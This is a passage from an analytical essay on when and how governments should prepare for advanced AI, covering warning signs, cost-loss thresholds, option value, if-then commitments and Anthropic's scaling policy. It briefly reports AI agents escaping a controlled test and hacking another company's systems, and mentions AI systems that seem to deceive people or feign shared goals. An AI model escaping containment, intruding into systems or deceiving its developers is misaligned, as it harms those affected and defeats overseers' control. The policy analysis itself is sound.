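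The harm from acting early depends on what the government does. If it trains inspectors who turn out to be unnecessary, it has wasted some money and can stop. If it passes a bad law, companies and officials may adapt to the law and then defend it, which is presumably what Bengio and colleagues mean by entrenching. Weak evidence therefore justifies research and training more easily than permanent restrictions.

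### Will there ever be an agreed alarm?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people who plan to wait for a clear sign that AGI is near will never get one. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing.

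Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to seem calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky predicted that there would be many signs of AGI approaching, but that experts would be able to explain away any sign short of AGI itself. Even the people closest to a discovery can miss how near it is. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky suspects that many people who say they are too uncertain to act are really worried about what others would think. He suggests that they imagine everyone already agreed on a 50% chance of AGI by some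 date and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, something other than uncertainty about the date was stopping them.

Grace (2021) thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how people respond to danger, including fire alarms, which people often ignore. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a British Woolworths, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks concern usually spreads gradually, as evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to speak. The fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

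The events of 2026 allow a partial test. That summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training, and leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

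By then a majority of Americans were worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Ten days later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In an October poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

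It is harder to say how much of this the incidents caused. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll of 1,277 people had a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could be chance. Many people may already have been worried.

*Warning Shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that single events no longer stand out because AI now advances so often that most people can't tell a huge step from an ordinary one. That may be true of new models, but it seems less true of public warnings, since 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

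So Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how far concern could spread without an alarm. People probably have little reason now to be embarrassed by a view that most of the public shares. He also predicted that any general panic would come after something like a Hollywood film and focus on fairly trivial dangers. Grace's account better fits public opinion in 2026. Americans worry about their jobs, but they also worry about human survival and want the government to keep AI under human control.

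Yudkowsky's narrower claim has held up so far. These poll questions are about speed and safety, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without expecting AGI by any particular date. Experts who know the year's incidents well still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. People also disagree about what to do. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most thought the country had to compete. President Trump still opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage.

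Anyone who plans to wait for a clearer sign should say what the sign is and how much time it would leave to prepare. Byrnes, who put this question to Bouchard, argued that if AGI comes from a new approach such as LeCun's, most people won't feel any urgency until that approach does something obviously impressive that language models can't do. He guessed that AGI would then be zero to two years away.

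## How much preparation does a given probability warrant?

A precaution is worth taking when the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. A 1% chance of very large harm can justify a cheap precaution, but not a very expensive one or one that nobody has reason to think would work. Preparations that take years have to begin while people still disagree about whether they will need them.

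### The cost-loss threshold

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L and has a probability p of happening. A measure that costs C would prevent a share r of that loss. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays for itself:

p > C / (r × L)

For the official who wants to train people to inspect advanced AI systems, suppose that the training costs $1 million (C), the disaster she fears would cost $1 billion (L), and inspectors would have a 10% chance of preventing it (r). These figures are invented. The threshold is $1 million ÷ (0.1 × $1 billion), or 1%.

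Here p is the chance of the disaster, not the chance of AGI. The official puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 15%. If she thinks AGI would then have a 10% chance of causing the disaster, p is 1.5% and the training is worth its cost. If she put the chance of AGI by 2032 at only 5%, p would be 0.5% and the training wouldn't be worth its cost.

A higher probability also justifies doing more, because each extra measure usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose the ministry could buy three further measures at $1 million each, which would prevent another 5%, 2% and 0.5% of the loss. Their thresholds are 2%, 5% and 20%. The official, who puts p at 1.5%, should pay only for the inspectors. A colleague who puts p at 10%, almost seven times as high, should also pay for the inspectors, along with the first two of the further measures.

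### When the rule gives bad advice

The hardest number to estimate is usually r. If inspectors would prevent only one disaster in a hundred, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If they would prevent none, the training isn't worth buying at any probability. Someone unsure of r should use a probability-weighted average. For example, a measure with a 1 in 10 chance of preventing 10% of the loss, and otherwise no effect, has an r of 1%. When fergusq argued that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, he was in effect saying that r is close to zero, which a higher estimate of p would not rebut.

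A measure can also make things worse, in which case r is negative. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up some AI research now could make later progress less sudden, because researchers would already have found many of the improvements. Someone who thinks the world mainly needs more time would expect this to increase the danger, and could oppose it even if they agreed with MacAskill and Moorhouse about p and L.

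The rule also fails if L has no limit, for the same reason that Pascal's wager does. The threshold would then be zero, and the rule would recommend both halting AI research and racing ahead so that a careful company builds transformative AI first. Even with a finite L, people have to count gains and losses in the same way. Someone who includes the lives of future generations in L should also count against any delay what those generations would lose by getting the benefits of AI later.

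Finally, the rule compares a measure only with doing nothing. At 1.5%, the inspectors save an average of $1.5 million for every $1 million spent. If monitoring for disease outbreaks would save $5 million for the same money, a ministry that can afford only one should choose the monitoring unless p is above 5%. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who compare the cost of preparing with a catastrophe can defend almost any amount of spending, because every extra dollar looks small by comparison. Comparing the measure with other uses of the money is the best protection against this mistake.

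### Preparations that take years

Some preparations have a long lead time, which is the time they need before they work. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, and training the inspectors takes five years. If the ministry starts now, the chance that AGI arrives before the inspectors are ready is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If it starts in five years, they will be ready in ten, and the chance of being too late is

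1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Starting now is still a gamble, but waiting adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of being too late. With the official's other figures, the delay raises the expected loss by about $1.75 million. It saves the ministry only about $230,000 on average, because there is a 23% chance that AGI arrives during the wait and the ministry never pays for the training. (This ignores interest and the inspectors' salaries once they are trained.)

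Byrnes expects a new route to AGI to come with only zero to two years of warning. A ministry would then have time to send extra inspectors to a company, but not to train them.

Byrnes objected more generally to waiting until the estimated time left before AGI equals the estimated time needed to prepare. He called this a terrible model, because nobody will know either number until it is too late, and there is already plenty of useful work to do. He thinks people should have been doing more of it in 2015, in 2005 and even in 1995.

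Bouchard had kept his forecast separate from the question of when to prepare. He thought the answer to that question would also depend on how suddenly AI improves, how hard it is to control, and what technology AGI uses. He expected it to be hard to make a strong case for any course of action while all of that was unknown.

A forecast affects when to start preparing because p depends on it, though Bouchard is right that it doesn't settle the question. At his 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032, a measure that could help only before 2032 would have to be extremely cheap or extremely effective. Training that would still be useful in 2045 is much easier to justify. Byrnes is right about the danger of scheduling a preparation to finish just in time, but useful work isn't necessarily the best use of money. Researchers trying to make AI safe in 1995 wouldn't have known that it would be built from large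 neural networks trained on text, so r would probably have been low for much of their work.

### Planning for the median date

Someone who plans to finish a preparation on her median date for AGI has, by her own estimate, a 50% chance of being too late. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is between 13 and 14 years away. A planner who needs five years to prepare and aims for that date would start more than eight years from now. If she started now, her chance of being too late would be 23%.

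Planning only for the most likely period is no better. In his Forethought essay, Ord calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the next term because it is the most likely would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

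Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, since the world will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, with a 10% risk of disaster, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, with a 4% risk because people have had time to prepare. Early arrival then contributes 2 percentage points of risk and later arrival 3.2, so early arrival accounts for about 38% of the total risk although it is only 20% likely.

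The later years still contain most of the danger in this example, so they shouldn't be ignored. Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI's risks may be doing too little to prepare for a late one. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and get noticed. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

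The choice between a quick project and a slow one depends on how likely AGI is to arrive each year. Suppose a quick project takes one year and prevents 4% of the loss, while a slow one takes ten years and prevents 10%. If the chance of AGI is 5% each year, the quick project has a 95% chance of being ready in time and the slow one has a 60% chance. On average, the quick project then prevents 3.8% of the loss and the slow one prevents 6%, so the slow one is better. If the chance is 20% each year, the averages fall to 3.2% for the quick project and 1.1% for the slow one, so the quick one is better.

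Many people with "long" timelines now have enough reason to start some of the preparation that takes a long time. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes an older debate between people who said that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades and that the world had better prepare, and people who said that it wouldn't and that preparing was a waste of time. Ord notes that many people on the long side now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is the timeline the short side used to give as its reason to start preparing.

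### What waiting is good for

Work done later is usually better informed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, a chemist who spends years searching by hand will bring discoveries forward by only a few years. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, because they expect it to come late. They would still like a few people to become experts in it.

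Early work may also address the wrong technology, which is the risk Byrnes takes by studying LeCun's design. Ord adds that the leading companies, the politics of AI and the main technology could all be different by 2035, so plans that depend on today's details should get less weight the later one expects AI to arrive. But he thinks work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, and this can matter more than the risk that the work comes too late.

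The best reason to wait is that some measures are hard to undo. Sarma and colleagues point out that a badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups that can't afford lawyers, and can discourage research, a loss nobody will ever be able to measure. These harms are easier to overlook than a disaster because they are spread out, come later and are harder to picture.

Waiting in order to learn more before an irreversible decision has what economists call option value. Suppose a government is considering a strict licensing law that it could never repeal. The law would cost 10. There is a 20% chance that a dangerous kind of AI is on the way, in which case the law would prevent a loss of 100. If the government passes the law now, its average gain is

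0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

Now suppose that in a year the government will know for certain whether the danger is real. If it waits, it will pay for the law only when the law is needed, so its average gain is

0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18

The option to wait is worth 8, even though passing the law immediately would have been better than never passing it.

This assumes that the danger can't arrive during the year. If the danger is real and has a chance q of arriving before the government can act, the value of waiting falls to 18 × (1 − q), and waiting is better than acting only if q is below about 44%. The value of waiting also depends on getting new evidence during the year. Without it, the government faces the same decision after a year without protection. Since tests of AI systems are becoming less reliable, governments shouldn't assume that another year will resolve much of the uncertainty.

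Making a law easier to repeal reduces the advantage of waiting. Suppose the government could pass the law now, pay 2 for the first year, and repeal it if the danger turned out not to be real. The average gain from acting now would rise from 10 to 16.4, because there is an 80% chance of wasting only 2. Waiting would then be better only if q were below about 9%.

The most drastic proposals are usually hard to reverse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For an agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI, it recommends an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the limit. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months'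 notice, a period chosen because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. But companies that expected the limit to end could spend the fixed period preparing to race.

Waiting can also destroy an option. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might agree now that whichever country first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Neither knows which will win, and each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. (It might also have little reason to keep a promise it made earlier, which is a serious weakness of the idea.)

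### Measures that help even if strong AI is distant

A measure is much easier to justify if it has benefits that don't depend on AI. If it brings other benefits worth B, the threshold becomes

p > (C − B) / (r × L)

If the official's inspectors also find $800,000 worth of faults in ordinary government software, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. If they find more than $1 million worth, the training pays for itself even if AGI never comes. People often call such measures "low-regret", because nobody will much regret them if strong AI turns out to be distant.

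MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that much of the preparation they recommend would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives around particular dates. The table rates several proposals using these ideas, and the ratings are rough judgments.

| Measure | Main cost | Lead time | Value if strong AI is distant |
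|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI systems | Salaries and equipment | Years | High, because governments already need to test current systems |
| Letting officials use the best AI models and training them to do so | Staff time and security checks | Months to years | High |
| Disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and more general antiviral drugs | Large public spending | Months for stockpiles, years for the rest | High, because pandemics have other causes |
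| Better unemployment insurance and retraining | Low to set up, high when many people use it | Years of legislation and administration | Moderate, because people also lose jobs in recessions |
| An agreed sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development dramatically | Very low | Months | Low |
| Strict safety rules that make sense only if AGI is near | Compliance costs and lost research | Months to years | Low, and possibly harmful |
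| An international limit on training AI | Delayed or lost benefits of AI | Probably years of negotiation | Probably negative |

The preparations in the upper rows are the easiest to justify, whichever timeline one expects. The claim that preparation costs little doesn't apply to the last two rows, which require a much higher probability and a much better estimate of r. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise calls for stronger justification for more extraordinary measures.

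Low-regret measures can still be a poor use of money. A stockpile that expires before anyone needs it still cost money, and it is easy to call any budget "useful anyway." Someone who defends a measure this way should be willing to defend it at p = 0, or say how much of the case depends on AI.

A government can also prepare a measure before putting it into effect. Sarma and colleagues think it can wait for unemployment to rise before paying workers more generous benefits, but that it has to build the payment system years earlier. For dangerous abilities, they would act before a model's release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is already a concern when it exists only inside a company. They admit that many of these preparations won't be ready if AGI arrives by 2029, as some AI company leaders predict, and they take that as a reason to start immediately and prioritize the quickest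 measures.

### Adaptation buffers

For some dangers, the first sign may come early enough to be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner considers AI that could help a novice shut down a power grid or make smallpox. The cost of building the most capable model keeps rising, but once one model has an ability, the cost of building another that has it falls quickly. Something that first requires a world-class computing centre may run on a powerful gaming laptop a couple of years later.

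Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining an ability and criminals getting models that can do the same. During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and have a limited time to strengthen their defences. They could help water and electricity companies improve their security, check who is ordering synthetic DNA, or build systems that detect outbreaks sooner. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of work "societal adaptation" because it reduces how much harm an ability does once it has spread to a given extent.

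Toner prefers this to trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until anyone with enough land could extract it from the soil. Governments would have to watch more and more people while catching fewer of the dangerous ones. But she supports short delays, such as when a company keeps a new model private for a year or two, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of dangerous abilities also lengthen it, by letting people start preparing earlier.

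A buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than the defences take to build. If a new hacking ability spreads in two years and a power company needs four to replace its equipment, the company has to start two years before any model has the ability. Toner thought in April 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if progress is so fast that several such threats arrive together within a few years. She also expects adaptation to work less well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

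### Deciding now what to do later

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a specific sign appears. It offers some of the benefit of waiting, because nobody bears the burden of the measure until it is needed, and it saves the time people would otherwise spend, after the sign appears, arguing about what to do.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it with an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is an AI model that can advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form from which even a determined user can't get that advice, and has to store it so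 securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both has to stop until it can.

People with very different timelines can accept such a promise without first settling their disagreement. Someone who expects the ability next year thinks the safeguards will come into force soon, while someone who expects it in 30 years thinks the company has agreed to little more than running some tests. The company's security staff also know from the promise what they need to have ready.

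The "if" is hard to test. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make the weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody could responsibly run it. Most companies have used much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those probably can't do the harder task, but a good result doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore recommends acting when the tests suggest that the ability is close, without waiting for proof.

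By 2024, three leading companies had published thresholds of this kind. OpenAI rated its models' abilities in several dangerous areas as low, medium, high or critical. After safeguards, a model had to rate medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. Anthropic defined a series of safety levels and promised to pause if it couldn't meet the requirements of the next level in time. Google DeepMind also named dangerous levels of ability, but mostly decided case by case which safeguards each one required.

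Karnofsky warned that promises by companies would probably not be enough. Competition would tempt them to continue, and a careful company that paused might fall behind a careless one. He therefore suggested that early promises could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was about to overtake it. He thought governments would eventually have to enforce the commitments, probably with international cooperation.

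In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise to pause. The old version required the company to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be sure the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version allows more flexible responses. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

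The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a public roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes may help outsiders notice a danger, but they don't oblige the company to stop when somebody finds one.

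Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the change to the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

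Even if Karnofsky is right about the wording, the change shows how little outsiders could rely on the promise. When rivals are close behind, a pause costs a company the most and reduces the danger the least, since a rival may build the same thing a few months later. In the cost-loss rule, competition therefore raises C and lowers r. A government that had delayed its own preparations because Anthropic had promised to pause would have lost more than two years.

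The idea has spread beyond that promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first one, and that the frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law changes a company's incentives because its competitors have to obey it too. Transformer describes a related proposal for governments to plan in advance which policies they might use if particular AI abilities or harms appear.

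People may also refuse to act when a sign does appear. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments a careful person would have written in 2020. One likely trigger would have been an AI that seems to deceive people or pretends to share their goals. The post argues that this and other likely triggers have now happened or nearly happened, so companies should pause. Someone could reply that people in 2020 would have chosen the wrong signs because they knew less about how AI would develop. Both sides could be right about different signs, but a company that decides afterwards which signs were wrong can easily excuse its own inaction.

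Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic tripwires for a similar reason. AI systems have passed professional exams and many tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy very much. Sarma and colleagues would rather use signs of AI progress to prompt officials to reconsider their plans. For example, a government that had assumed AGI was distant would need to revisit that assumption if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a similar sign, the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

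An automatic rule may force a company or government to do something foolish if the warning sign was badly chosen, and a promise to reconsider may lead to no action. The choice between them should depend on how much harm the response would do if it were a mistake. A rule can be automatic if it only requires inspecting a model or delaying its release by a month, because a mistake would do little harm. If the response is to stop AI development across a whole country, officials should have to re-examine the evidence first, but they should agree beforehand on who will decide and by what date.

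## What separates reasonable preparation from alarmism?

Alarmism means being more confident of a danger than the evidence supports, or demanding a more drastic measure than the evidence justifies. Complacency is the same mistake in the other direction. A frightening conclusion isn't necessarily alarmist. An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid for months can announce that it will hit a city without being alarmist, but announcing it after a single blurry photograph would be alarmist even if the asteroid did hit.

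People can make a poor forecast about AI and still propose a reasonable response, or the reverse. An engineer who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2028 is overconfident, but asking only that the government hire ten people to test AI systems is sensible. Someone else may carefully estimate the chance at 2% and then demand a permanent worldwide ban, which needs far more support than that estimate provides.

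Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs because he thinks that building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. If he is right, the halt is proportionate, so calling it hysterical doesn't answer him. A critic has to show that the evidence doesn't support his belief. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, at least attempts this, arguing that the book makes an extraordinary claim and supports it with thought experiments and unexamined premises.

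### What a bystander can check

People who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about who is an alarmist. But a bystander can check several things without knowing how near AGI is.

| What to check | A sign of alarmism | A sign of complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and definition | "AGI is coming," with no odds and no definition | "AGI is hype," with no odds and no definition |
| Cost in proportion to the evidence | Demanding a very costly measure on the strength of a weak forecast | Refusing even a cheap measure until someone has proof |
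| Reversibility | Making a measure permanent when a temporary one would do | Letting an opportunity pass that won't return |
| Value if the forecast is wrong | Choosing a measure that is useless unless AGI is near | Relying on a plan that works only if AGI is distant |
| Signs that would change the person's mind | Nothing could lower the concern | Nothing could raise it |
| Record of revising | Replacing a failed date with a later one, without explanation | Replacing a failed objection with a new one, without explanation |

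When a warning doesn't include a probability, listeners can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 95%, and this affects how much trust they lose after a false alarm. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being right, and heeding it would then prevent 100 units of harm, so on average it prevents 10. But the people giving it sound certain, and if nothing happens they lose 30% of their audience for a later warning, which has a 50% chance of being right and could also prevent 100 units of harm. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 30, or 13.5 units, so the first warning does more harm than good.

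If they had said "10%", fewer people might have listened, cutting the benefit to 6. But they might also have lost only 5% of their later audience, for an average loss of 2.25. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much trust a confident false alarm loses. In a comment on Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a defender of work on AI risk worried that too much modesty would weaken a warning exactly when people need it. That worry would be justified if a confident false alarm also lost only 5% of the audience, though exaggerating would still mislead people.

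The checks on cost, reversibility and value if the forecast is wrong follow from the rule that a measure should prevent more expected harm than it costs. They also apply to measures taken by whole countries. In issue 473 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a RAND paper on superintelligence which argues that the United States should spend money now on keeping its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

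Agreeing on which signs should change someone's mind is harder. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the people who accuse their company, Mechanize, of endangering the world have no standard argument and no single text that a critic could answer. One reader replied that accepting only empirical evidence is unreasonable. That is fair, since nobody can run an experiment to see whether superintelligence kills everyone. But people who expect it to can still name findings that would reassure them before it is built, such as several generations of more capable models that never deceive their developers.

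Changing one's mind is a good sign if the person explains why. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Wiblin also recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but by the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back towards shorter ones. People who change their views this quickly may be responding to better systems or following each other. If forecasters say which results changed their estimates, and by how much, others can tell which it is.

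These checks help people decide how far to trust a warning when they can't judge the danger for themselves. Someone who passes all of them can still be wrong, and someone who fails them may be right.

### What a false alarm costs

Bouchard expects investors' enthusiasm for AI to collapse, and fears that people who predicted imminent AGI will learn nothing from it. Some may reinterpret their predictions until they seem to have been right, as Bouchard thinks Ray Kurzweil does. Others may postpone the date. Elon Musk has said nearly every year since about 2018 that Teslas would drive themselves within roughly a year. One reader who thought Bouchard far too confident still agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how close AGI is and would lose some credibility.

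False alarms can also take attention from other problems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's effects on the climate, arguing that people aren't organized to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, worries that armed forces will expect too much of AI and stumble into long wars that AI fails to win for them. He also thinks a financial crisis caused by a rapid retreat from AI could threaten global security more than any intelligence explosion.

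Attention isn't strictly limited, and in 2026 polls Americans worried about both their jobs and human survival. Money is more limited, and one of Bouchard's readers pointed out that funds spent on AI safety might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament. Another replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the spending despite that loss, because ignoring AI would also do harm if it arrived. The first reader answered that this depends on how likely AI is to arrive later and how dangerous other catastrophes are. That seems right, so a 10% estimate alone isn't enough to decide how to divide the budget.

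Some measures could also increase the danger. The same critic listed Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on illegal data centres, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for countries to sabotage rivals that go too far, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's call to race China. A defender said that Yudkowsky and Hendrycks were only describing what would follow from their strategies. But a government can't credibly threaten an airstrike unless it is willing to carry one out. Anyone who supports such a plan therefore needs evidence that the plan would reduce the danger, as well as evidence that the danger is real.

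People may also make drastic decisions in their own lives. Bouchard has called it extremely imprudent to plan an entire life around near-term AGI. A 30-year-old who stops saving for retirement because she thinks AGI may arrive by 2030 will have some extra spending money, but if it doesn't arrive by then, she may have lost years of savings she can't easily replace. Taking a job in AI safety is usually easier to reverse, especially if it teaches her skills that other employers want.

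### Can belief in AGI bring it closer?

The writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because the winner would gain so much. Fisher and Severini think this makes the belief that AGI is inevitable self-reinforcing. A company or government that holds this belief doesn't want a rival to get AGI first, so it spends more and moves faster, and its rivals do the same. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

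The AI Now Institute similarly argues that companies that need money for ever larger data centres can attract investors by promising that AGI is near. It says people who warn of extinction help these companies, because a machine that could kill everyone sounds powerful and worth having. It calls this a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. Warnings about Chinese AI have also encouraged increasingly aggressive export controls.

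This is partly true. OpenAI's founders announced the company in 2015 with a statement about the enormous benefits and dangers of human-level AI. But the institute goes too far when it says that the people who warn most loudly have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. By the autumn of 2026, after months of warnings and several serious incidents, far more Americans wanted AI development to slow down than to speed up.

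The belief that AGI is close can attract money and talent, but it can't supply ideas that researchers still lack. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute says the program failed even by its own standards. If AGI is far off, a race towards it mostly wastes money. The belief does more harm if it is true, because a race could then bring AGI sooner and leave less time to make it safe.

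If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, saying so may encourage the race to build it. But keeping quiet would leave governments less prepared, and it probably wouldn't slow AI companies, whose leaders already expect AGI soon. She can reduce the harm of speaking by not describing a 20% chance as inevitable, and by saying what effects she thinks a race would have.

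### When earlier warnings haven't come true

Critics sometimes argue that because people have warned about AI before and nothing terrible happened, the next warning is probably wrong too. Scott Alexander answers with a story in which a doctor tells some people not to take 100 mg of a drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. They take it and are fine. She says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and they are fine each time. They decide that she is a fraud, take 1,000 mg and die.

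Alexander's point is that "this might be the time" isn't a failed prediction when nothing happens. Suppose the doctor starts out 90% sure that the drug becomes deadly at some dose up to 1,000 mg, and thinks every dose in that range is equally likely to be the limit. After 500 mg proves safe, the chance that the drug is deadly anywhere in the range falls to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82%

The safe doses make it slightly less likely that the drug has a deadly limit. But if it has one, the limit must lie between 500 and 1,000 mg. She originally gave a 45% chance to there being a limit in that range and should now give it 82%, so the next dose is more dangerous than it looked at the start.

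The same could be true of AI if larger models eventually become dangerous. Every model so far has been safe enough to release, but that doesn't show that one ten times the size will be. Skeptics dispute the story's assumption that there is a dangerous level to reach. Nearly every drug becomes deadly at some dose, but nobody knows whether AI has such a limit. If the doctor had started out only 10% sure that the drug had a deadly dose, 500 safe milligrams would have reduced her estimate to about 5%.

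Alexander's defence also covers only cautious warnings. If the doctor had said three times that the next dose was 90% likely to kill, and everyone had survived, that outcome would be 729 times as probable if the risk had been 10% each time as if it had been 90% (0.9³ ÷ 0.1³). Her patients would then have good reason to stop trusting her numbers, but they still shouldn't take 1,000 mg without better evidence that it is safe.

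### Should reporting duties need less evidence than bans?

*Beware of non evidence based argumentation* argues that evidence about AI risk should meet the standard of evidence-based policy. In 2025, researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that this kind of standard can backfire, because a government that regulates only what scientists have already established will systematically neglect risks that are new or hard to study. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

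They want the first AI regulations to produce more evidence, for example by requiring developers to register their models, assess the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The developers hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to publish, so a government that waits for outsiders to prove a danger may be asking for evidence that only the developers could supply.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, put more emphasis on basing AI policy on sound evidence, but they also want policy to generate that evidence. They propose encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring more transparency, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. The two groups agree on much of what a government should do first. It is harder to decide what a government should do about a severe danger while evidence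 is still being gathered.

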